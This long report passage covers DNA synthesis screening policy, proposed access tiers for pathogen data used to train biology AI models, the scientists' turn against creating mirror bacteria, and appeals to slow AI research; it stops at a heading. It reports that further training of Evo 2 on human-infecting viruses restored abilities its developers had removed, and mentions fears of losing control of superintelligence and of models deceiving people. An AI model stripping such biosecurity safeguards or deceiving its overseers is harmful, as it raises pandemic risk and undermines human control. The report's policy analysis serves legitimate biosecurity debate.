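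Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, worked with several partners to assess more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which Sentinel Bio staff wrote for the Washington think tank IFP, gives three reasons. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic virus uses synthetic DNA. An order for DNA shows who the customer is and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes shows only who the customer is. And long, accurate pieces of DNA are hard to make, so only about 200 companies sell them, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

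Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its staff also report a large exception. A person who already has a live pathogen can modify it, which is much easier than building one. The staff consider collections of live pathogens a comparably important control point.

Someone who has the DNA must still turn it into a virus. Sentinel Bio helped fund a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks, some of them with AI models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help novices complete the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, although those who used them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. No one is known to have made a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

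### How a company checks an order

In the first of three screening steps, the company confirms the customer's identity and institution and checks whether they appear on sanctions lists. It may also read the customer's publications to see whether the order fits their work.

Software then compares the ordered sequence with a database. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes the "best match" method, in which the software finds the closest known sequence and flags the order if that match belongs to a harmful pathogen.

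Finally, a specialist examines the flagged orders. Gammack, who runs a company that sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The last step is expensive because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so most alarms are false. Suppose a million orders include ten malicious ones, and the software flags all ten along with 1% of the rest. Reviewers then have to examine about 10,000 orders, of which about one in a thousand is malicious.

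The software costs little, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical order for a gene-length piece costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the assisted check adds less than 2%.

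### Who screens

Companies began to screen orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both sequences and customers. Gammack calls this useful but largely an honour system, in which a company that skips the checks may win the order.

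There is no reliable public count of the companies that screen. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that most suppliers belong to the consortium, which has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity. But market share is a poor measure of security, because an attacker needs only one small supplier that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies, by number, to screen by 2030, which implies that fewer do so now. Tests have found gaps in screening, including at companies that said they screened.

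Screening by only some suppliers reduces risk much more if they also report suspicious customers. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and an attacker picks suppliers at random. An attacker who tries up to five suppliers has a 67% chance of finding one that doesn't screen if the others only refuse the order. If the first refusal also leads to an arrest, the chance is 20%.

IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen orders, because such lists also show which suppliers don't. Any rule that requires scientists to buy only from approved companies has this problem, since scientists need to know which companies are approved. A law that requires every supplier in a country to screen orders avoids the problem.

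### The American rules

In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025), a guide for these companies, lists duties such as checking customers who order sequences of concern and keeping records. To qualify, a company only had to state that it complied. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace these rules, in the same executive order that led to the ban on dangerous virus experiments.

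The replacement came 15 months late. Meanwhile, companies were preparing for a stricter standard, due on 13 October 2026, requiring them to catch sequences with dangerous functions even if these do not resemble anything on a list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had still not issued its promised guidance.

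The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains its terms. People and institutions with federal life-science funding may buy DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 letters or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test whether the screening works. Grant holders who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole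 institution.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article, reports three specialists' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part quickly. Kevin Esvelt, who had criticised the search for wild viruses, welcomed the policy but objected that it covers only scientists with federal funding. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that machines already in use are exempt, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take them back.

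The restriction to federal money is the most serious gap. Screening matters most for private buyers without grants, because university biologists are easy to identify and have careers to lose. Suppliers that serve both groups may decide to screen everyone, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Congress could close this gap. On 29 January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton and his Democratic co-sponsor, Amy Klobuchar, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that it would cover every company selling to American customers, and that auditors would test the screening.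 In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). By mid-November neither the bill nor its House counterpart had become law, and NTI was hoping for a combined version in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

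Large suppliers may also want regulation because small competitors would find it harder to afford. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) reply in *Competitive Compliance* that uniform standards and free screening tools reduce this disadvantage. The cost figures support this for screening sequences, but a small company would still need somebody qualified to review the alarms.

### Britain, Europe and the rest of the market

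Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The government has since called mandatory screening a priority, and it has commissioned a survey of suppliers. A minister told Parliament in February 2026 that officials had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to present its cost-benefit study of mandatory screening, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

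RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* reports that screening in the EU is still largely voluntary and uneven. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make it compulsory. Screening is one of the few new requirements in the bill, which mostly relaxes rules on biotechnology. New Zealand has also introduced legislation.

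American rules can influence foreign suppliers that want to sell to American laboratories. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks this commercial pressure may spread screening without a treaty. At least one supplier, a German company, told Sentinel Bio's staff that it had started using a better screening program because its customers needed to meet the conditions of American grants. The pressure is weaker on companies that sell mainly within China, where a third of the suppliers are.

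### Where screening ends

Screening works best on long pieces of DNA, because short fragments contain less information for software to use in identifying dangerous sequences. Up to five times as many companies make short fragments as long ones. A supplier also can't see what its customers buy from other suppliers. Some companies and researchers have begun to plan a clearing house where suppliers could compare suspicious orders.

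In November 2026, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who support screening, conceded in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical progress was weakening it. They wrote that scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces, so checking only long ones is no longer enough by itself. They also think many current methods may need repair because of advances in AI. They expect better software to keep up, but say they will give screening a lower priority if it doesn't. Sentinel Bio is starting a programme on other control points, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

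### Five levels of data

DNA suppliers check what people make, while *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) addresses what people can learn to design. It proposes restricting a small part of the data that developers use to train AI models for biology. Such models learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text.

The developers of two of these models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on many viruses because they feared misuse. Both models then did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Some of the scientists who made the proposal later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, which restored some of the missing ability. Leaving out data therefore provides limited protection if the developer releases the model openly and others can still get the data.

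The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Despite the similar name, they do not correspond to the biosafety levels of laboratories.

| Level | What it holds | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | Everyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Users of a managed service that logs activity and limits downloads |
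| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and survival outside the body, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users who have proved their identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that may infect humans spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular use, inside a secure computing system |
| BDL-4 | Data on altered viruses that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than natural ones, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening in advance, under the closest monitoring |

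In the secure systems, approved scientists send their programs to the data and receive only results that somebody has checked. Researchers in England already study patients' medical records this way. Scientists could train models inside the system, but could not take out any trained on the most hazardous data.

Most data stay open because openness speeds up research and lets others check it, and because most biology has nothing to do with making a virus more dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most. The rules would apply only to new data, so virus sequences already in public databases would stay there.

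An independent board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as grant holders. Scientists would get a decision within a guaranteed time and could appeal it. These provisions respond to failures of earlier regulation. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer, and scientists have complained that some refusals seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to pay for building the secure system so that small laboratories can afford to comply. This funding would avoid some of the fixed costs that the pathogen rules imposed after 2001.

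They admit that the levels rest on an untested assumption that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, as well as their sequences, before it can design a more dangerous virus. But some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach works generally, restricting the measurements will achieve little, and the framework will need revision.

### Access to the models

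A developer can also restrict the model itself. Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, checks who wants to use it and records what they ask. It can give students the ordinary functions and reserve the hazardous ones for approved virologists. This requires the developer to keep control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them can run the model without supervision.

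The history of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, suggests how long such control may last. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024 but, largely for commercial reasons, let outsiders use it only through a website that limited what they could do. Scientists protested that they could not check the work, and in November the company released the code and offered the weights to academics on request. By then, other groups had published similar open models. Competitors could catch up within months because most of the training data were public. If the data had been scarce, limiting access to the model would probably have worked for longer.

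There is also no agreed standard for which biological models need protection. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the data proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*) that developers have no expert guidance on which data are risky and are making their best guess. Harvard's Belfer Center lists open models among the things that weaken the remaining barriers to misuse, since no company's safeguards apply to them.

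### Leaks and early warning

One objection to restricting data is that the restriction won't last, because a dishonest or careless user can copy a file, and another laboratory can repeat the measurements and publish them. The money might be better spent on detecting outbreaks early, for example by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. Detection would work whether or not the data had leaked, and would also help against natural diseases. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the American government's commission on biotechnology called in 2025 for the ability to detect the widest possible range of threats early. Gronvall supports DNA screening but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should give at least as much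 attention to AI's uses in defence as to its dangers.

Bloomfield and colleagues chose to cover only new data, partly because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. They argue that producing new data takes money and expertise, while computers and programming skill are now easy to get. Repeating a large set of measurements on dangerous viruses would require a laboratory that can handle such viruses, which few people have. The secure systems would also prevent users from downloading the most hazardous files.

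The proposal is good for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data but weak for BDL-1. Virus sequences are cheap to produce, many are already public, and hospitals around the world will keep publishing them. Restricting new ones would inconvenience many scientists while withholding little from a determined developer. The restrictions also depend on other countries with major laboratories adopting similar rules, as the proposal acknowledges.

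IFP replies to the case for early warning that defences take years to reach everyone. The covid vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet poor countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Early warning is worth much less without a vaccine or enough protective equipment, and it comes only after somebody has been infected. This argument supports delaying threats, but it doesn't show that a dollar spent on data controls improves safety more than a dollar spent on detection. The case for large public spending is stronger for detection because natural outbreaks are certain to continue. Narrow rules for BDL-3 and BDL-4 should cost far less and affect few laboratories, so governments could reasonably fund both detection and data controls.

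### DNA and data as control points

Only some biological weapons require synthetic DNA. Gronvall points out that an attacker could use a natural pathogen or alter one by other means. DNA screening therefore protects mainly against extinct, inaccessible or newly designed viruses, which include some of the worst possibilities. Pathogen data are even less essential, because a skilled team could use trial and error instead of a model's predictions.

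Long DNA is still hard to make, but short DNA is easier, and the machines that make it are improving. Regulators face a problem like the one nuclear inspectors faced when centrifuges began to replace porous barriers to enrich uranium, but regulators still have time to put locks on most of the new machines before laboratories buy them. Measurements of dangerous viruses are also hard to produce, but once they exist, people can copy them as easily as an encryption program.

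Synthetic DNA has many legitimate users, who have no substitute for it, so restricting sales to a few buyers would do great damage to medicine. Screening avoids this because suppliers can read each order and tell a request for part of the smallpox genome from one for a harmless fluorescent protein. A uranium supplier can't do the same, because uranium looks the same whoever buys it. By contrast, few people use BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, and most of them could work inside a secure system, though more slowly.

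A DNA supplier may notice a dangerous order before shipping it, and its records can help the police later. Once a dataset is published, its creators cannot tell from a download what the user intends, and nobody can count the copies. They therefore have to decide on restrictions before the first release, when they know least about what future models will be able to do with the data.

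## Mirror life: scientists who gave up their own goal

An organism that spreads by itself would be even harder to recall than a published dataset. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues never to create a mirror bacterium, which would be such an organism. Nobody could build one yet, but some of the 38 had spent years working towards it.

### Molecules that don't fit

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation makes one match the other. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each molecule, and nobody knows why. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA of right-handed building blocks.

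Handedness matters because the molecules in a cell work by fitting together. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies can't use it for energy. In a mirror bacterium, every handed molecule would be reversed. With suitable food, it would work as well as an ordinary bacterium, but its molecules would not fit those of other living things. Evolution could not produce one, because it proceeds in small steps, and all these molecules would have to be reversed at once.

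Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, their warning in *Science*, why such an organism might be dangerous. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and the lining of the gut, and a healthy immune system kills them. It detects them with receptors that fit molecules of normal handedness, then cuts up their proteins and displays the pieces, which helps to start antibody production. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. If these defences failed, a mirror bacterium might multiply in the body without the special adaptations that ordinary pathogens need, and so infect an unusually wide range of animals and plants.

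Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest it. Its main weakness would be finding food, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients have no handedness, and many common bacteria can live on those alone.

Most antibiotics would not work either. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) suggests that scientists could slowly develop new drugs and vaccines for people but probably could not protect every threatened species.

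### What nobody can test

Some of these predictions are more certain than others. A virus needs its host's machinery to copy itself, so it almost certainly couldn't reproduce in a mirror cell. It is less certain that a mirror bacterium would evade immune systems, because scientists have tested single mirror molecules but never a whole mirror cell. They have only indirect evidence that a mirror bacterium would spread through soils and oceans.

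*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports several objections. Some pathogens carry sugar chains called glycans in both left- and right-handed forms, and the immune system can recognise both. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that anyone will build a mirror organism soon and puts the danger at "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first either, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind after considering the earlier steps of the immune response, because the cells that trigger it might never detect a mirror organism.

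The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board also qualifies its warning. In *Mirror Life*, it calls the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", but expects a catastrophic threat to humanity only "in some scenarios". Adamala and her co-authors call their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

Scientists could reduce the uncertainty about immunity by exposing immune cells to more mirror molecules, which doesn't require a living mirror cell. But they can't test the ecological predictions without creating a mirror organism, and by then a mistake might be irreversible.

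People can decide against building a mirror bacterium without settling this dispute, because the bacterium would bring so little benefit. Even if the warning had only a 1% chance of being right, and an escaped mirror bacterium would then kill only 1% of humanity, an escape would cause about 800,000 deaths on average. Stich objected in 1978 that banning research whenever a catastrophe is possible would rule out nearly all research. His objection is weaker here, because biologists can describe step by step how the harm might happen, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism.

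### How the pioneers changed their minds

In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror-image protein, other scientists had already warned in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes their advice that anyone planning to make such life should consider the matter in detail "before getting started". Biologists largely ignored the warning because a mirror cell seemed impossibly far off.

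In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. They hoped to use the bacteria to learn how cells work and to make long-lasting drugs. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool and that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation awarded about $4 million that year to a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Funders in China and Germany also supported mirror biology.

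The reassessment started outside the field, when Open Philanthropy, a foundation studying catastrophic biological risks, began in 2019 to fund Kevin Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him. He then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate in Chicago, and a group that included Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024 they asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

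Adamala told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risk herself. In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, she explains that she had concentrated on her own part of the project and was not equipped to judge its effects on health or the environment. She joined the early discussions only because she also happened to work on biosafety. She thinks the episode shows that scientists can regulate themselves, but also that they were lucky.

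The resulting article had 38 authors in nine countries, including two Nobel laureates, and came with a 299-page technical report. Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others.

Three things distinguished this warning from the one in 1992. The technical report gave other scientists a detailed argument to check. Experts on immunity and ecology had examined questions that the scientists building cells had never asked. And some of those giving the warning had something to lose. Adamala gave up her own project when she opposed mirror cells, so nobody could easily dismiss her as a rival or an outsider. But the technology had also advanced a great deal since 1992, so it's impossible to know how much each difference mattered. The number of authors also doesn't show how many other experts heard the argument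 and disagreed, since only people who were convinced became authors.

Publishing the warning was risky because it told malicious readers about a possible weapon. The risk was smaller than it would be for a new virus, since no small group could act on the information soon. Staying silent would have been dangerous too. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* cites the technical report's view that ordinary, well-intentioned research would probably lead to mirror life if nobody objected.

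### From an appeal to a funding rule

Scientists discussed the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester in 2025, and at the anniversary meeting at Asilomar. Much of this work goes through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others. The Sloan Foundation and other philanthropic funders have said they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

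UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a global forum in March 2026 to define red lines and improve monitoring. Both bodies can only advise governments. The American funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms and is binding, but it applies only to federal money.

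The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026. The meeting's hosts write in The Straits Times article *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* that there is still no binding global prohibition and no consensus on which earlier steps to restrict. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has convened a working group to recommend policies. The group's four leaders include Chenli Liu, a Chinese synthetic biologist who co-signed the 2024 warning, and Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council.

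### Stopping everyone

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, RAND, 31 July 2026) starts from the possibility that defence will become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Governments therefore can't wait for an accident before responding, and they can't rely on adjusting the rules as the danger grows, because there may be few reliable warning signs. Stopping enemies isn't enough either, because a mirror organism could spread worldwide wherever it was made. Somebody might build one because they reject the scientists' concerns, believe containment would work, or believe it would make a controllable weapon.

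Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work first with the major scientific powers, especially China, to share risk assessments and agree on norms early. They advise against secrecy because it would be impractical and create mistrust. They also want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so.

That promise is more credible than a similar promise about nuclear weapons, because a country gains nothing by answering one uncontrollable organism with another. The advice on openness also fits the history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where the secret police told scientists that the Americans were doing the same work.

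The plan is weaker on verification. Kalra and colleagues recommend monitoring, but inspectors need something to look for. Adamala and her co-authors suggest that governments consider tracking purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA. This would work better than tracking right-handed amino acids, because more than 20 approved medicines already contain them. But there may be several ways to make a mirror cell, and tracking these purchases might not detect all of them.

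### The living cell or the ribosome

Almost everyone in the debate agrees that nobody should make a living mirror organism, but they disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and joins amino acids into proteins. Chemists can already make mirror proteins by joining mirror amino acids themselves, but this is laborious. A working mirror ribosome might quickly make many different mirror proteins, including those a mirror cell would need.

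| Where research would stop | What scientists would give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror organism | Little of practical value | Almost all the preparatory work could already be public |
| A complete mirror genome, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell | Little, because drugs need only particular molecules | Somebody has to decide how many proteins are enough |
| A mirror ribosome | A possibly cheaper way to make mirror proteins | It restricts a tool that is not dangerous by itself |

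In the 2024 article, Adamala and her co-authors took the middle position. They wanted no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules or on most research into synthetic cells of normal handedness. Adamala, like some others, now sees the ribosome as the natural place to stop, because she thinks the remaining steps to mirror life would be fairly straightforward.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, disagrees. He told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that mirror ribosomes could make useful drugs more efficiently. He wants general guidelines for all organisms and molecules with unnatural components. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), participants in a British government roundtable in January 2025 raised a similar concern, that a ban on everything called mirror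 life could end beneficial work on medicines and materials.

Mirror molecules are already useful in medicine. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, which the body's enzymes cannot easily break down. But its makers did not need a mirror ribosome, and the World Health Organization expects that better chemical methods could produce enough mirror molecules for medicine. If so, patients would lose little from forgoing a mirror ribosome. They would lose more if chemical methods remain too expensive for large proteins, though nobody yet knows how much.

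Some scholars would rather pause the research at several points than set one fixed limit. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) proposes that scientists and others stop at set points on the way to mirror life to discuss whether to continue. John Evans is a social ethicist, and two of his four co-authors are synthetic biologists who also signed the 2024 warning. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* (Gillum and Daemmrich) similarly suggests "evidence gates", scientific milestones that would trigger a new assessment. Low-risk work could continue while researchers learned more about the dangers.

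A RAND scientist replied in *Issues in Science and Technology* that decision points restrain only people who follow rules. People who want to cause a catastrophe can't do the long, expensive groundwork for mirror life themselves, but they could use the results if legitimate laboratories did it. The scientist therefore wants a "firebreak", a gap too wide for such people ever to cross, even if this means losing some useful research.

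An invented example shows how much work scientists would have to leave undone to keep a malicious group from building a mirror cell. Suppose the whole project takes 1,000 researcher-years and the group can manage 20. If legitimate scientists publish 90% of the work, 100 researcher-years remain, which is too much for the group. If they publish 99%, only ten remain, and the group can complete the cell. Better tools also reduce the remaining work. If they halve it every five years, 100 researcher-years shrink to fewer than 20 within twelve years.

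The firebreak argument is convincing for the last steps toward mirror life, because a committee cannot take back a published method. It does not rule out setting earlier points for deciding whether to continue, while much of the work remains to be done. A mirror ribosome is probably close enough to mirror life to justify stopping before anyone builds one, at least until someone shows that an important drug depends on it.

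Even a strict rule on mirror ribosomes would not stop all research that could lead to mirror cells, because work on synthetic cells of normal handedness continues. In 2026 scientists at the University of Minnesota reported assembling a cell-like system from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Similar methods might one day help someone assemble a mirror cell, although this system was not alive in the usual sense and contained no mirror life.

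### Five conditions for restraint

*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, July 2026) reported that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism. Rahul Matthan, an Indian technology lawyer, wrote in Mint that the restraint held because of five conditions: researchers agreed that nobody could contain the harm, investors had put no money into building mirror organisms, the field was small enough for its members to act together, no government had made mirror life a race against rival countries, and the leading scientists were willing to give up their own projects. He thinks these conditions also explain why a similar appeal failed for artificial intelligence, and he suspects that some scientists would still be pursuing mirror life if any one had been missing.

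The first condition is not quite true of mirror life and does not seem necessary. Ellington is not convinced of the danger, and Zhu thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Agreement not to build the organism was what mattered, and people can reach it while disagreeing about the harm. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research also held, even though many scientists thought the danger was exaggerated.

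The absence of commercial money probably helped a great deal. In heritable genome editing, by contrast, companies have raised private funds and can look for a permissive country. A small community makes coordination easier, but Szilard failed in 1939 even though very few laboratories were studying neutrons from fission. Joliot, one of the pioneers, would not wait, so Matthan's last condition explains that failure better than the size of the field does.

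The effect of state rivalry is harder to assess. Fear of Germany made American physicists willing to keep their results secret in 1940, but it also drove the race for a bomb. China, Germany and the United States all funded mirror biology without treating a mirror cell as a source of strategic advantage. That could change quickly if one of them came to believe that another was secretly building a mirror cell.

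Matthan leaves out how little the scientists had to give up. They could keep making mirror molecules and synthetic cells, and the goal they abandoned was 10 to 30 years away. Researchers who stop a nearly finished experiment or a profitable product lose much more. The restraint also can't count as a proven success by the standard applied to earlier restrictions, because nobody is able to build a mirror cell yet.

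It is still a promising start, because the people best placed to do the work have declined and no one else is known to have taken it up. Starting early also gives governments time to negotiate before companies or armies depend on the technology. But the voluntary norm will become harder to keep as the goal gets closer. Glass told Noema that he can imagine a drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust its containment. Adamala and her co-authors reject even contained versions, because once one existed, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy.

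## Artificial intelligence: appeals to researchers to stop or slow down

Since 2023, AI researchers have faced calls to stop or slow down work that already earns their employers billions of dollars. The biologists who gave up mirror life, by contrast, abandoned a goal that was at least ten years away and had no investors. The calls to AI researchers have come from outsiders, colleagues and finally the heads of their own companies. Most of these people fear that humanity will lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task.

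### Two appeals from outside the companies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The letter said that laboratories should use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments should impose a moratorium if laboratories refused to pause. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, it argued that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Elon Musk.

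EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* sums up the result as "Ignored by labs". Musk had signed the call for everyone to stop, but four months later he announced an AI company of his own, xAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that he has since indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him.

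Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for laboratory research but weaker for institutions, because inspectors, laws and ways of checking compliance take years to set up, and AI employees were complaining in 2026 that these did not exist.

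In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the three had signed the pause letter, and the declaration did not commit them to any action.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, soon counted more than 50,000 signatures. Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In the organisers' own polling, 64% of the public agreed with the call, while 5% favoured carrying on as before.

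No company changed its plans, and the call's wording made it easy for them to carry on. Like the 2015 statement on editing human embryos, it set no date and named nobody to decide when its conditions were met. It also concerned a system that did not exist, so a laboratory could keep training larger models without openly defying the call.

### A letter from the employees

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor.

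The signers thought that their companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said nobody was slowing down because each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of progress.

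The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause. Fortune (2026) suggests that the careful wording may reflect government action already under way. That summer, Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

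These signers sacrificed less than Kate Adamala, who gave up her mirror cell, because none of them promised to stop any of their own work. But they were harder to dismiss than the signers of 2023, because they were doing the research themselves. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), Robert O'Callahan, who signed, writes that some critics attribute hidden motives to anyone who wants AI regulation, such as a wish to advertise their products. He answers that every signer he knows is sincere. He is probably right, but sincere people can keep doing work that worries them if they think others will do it anyway.

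The letter had some political effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the next day that he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down. On 4 September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety urged the companies to work together. Later that month the United States and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which lets the governments warn each other after something has gone wrong. This is much less than the signers wanted.

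### Amodei's three steps

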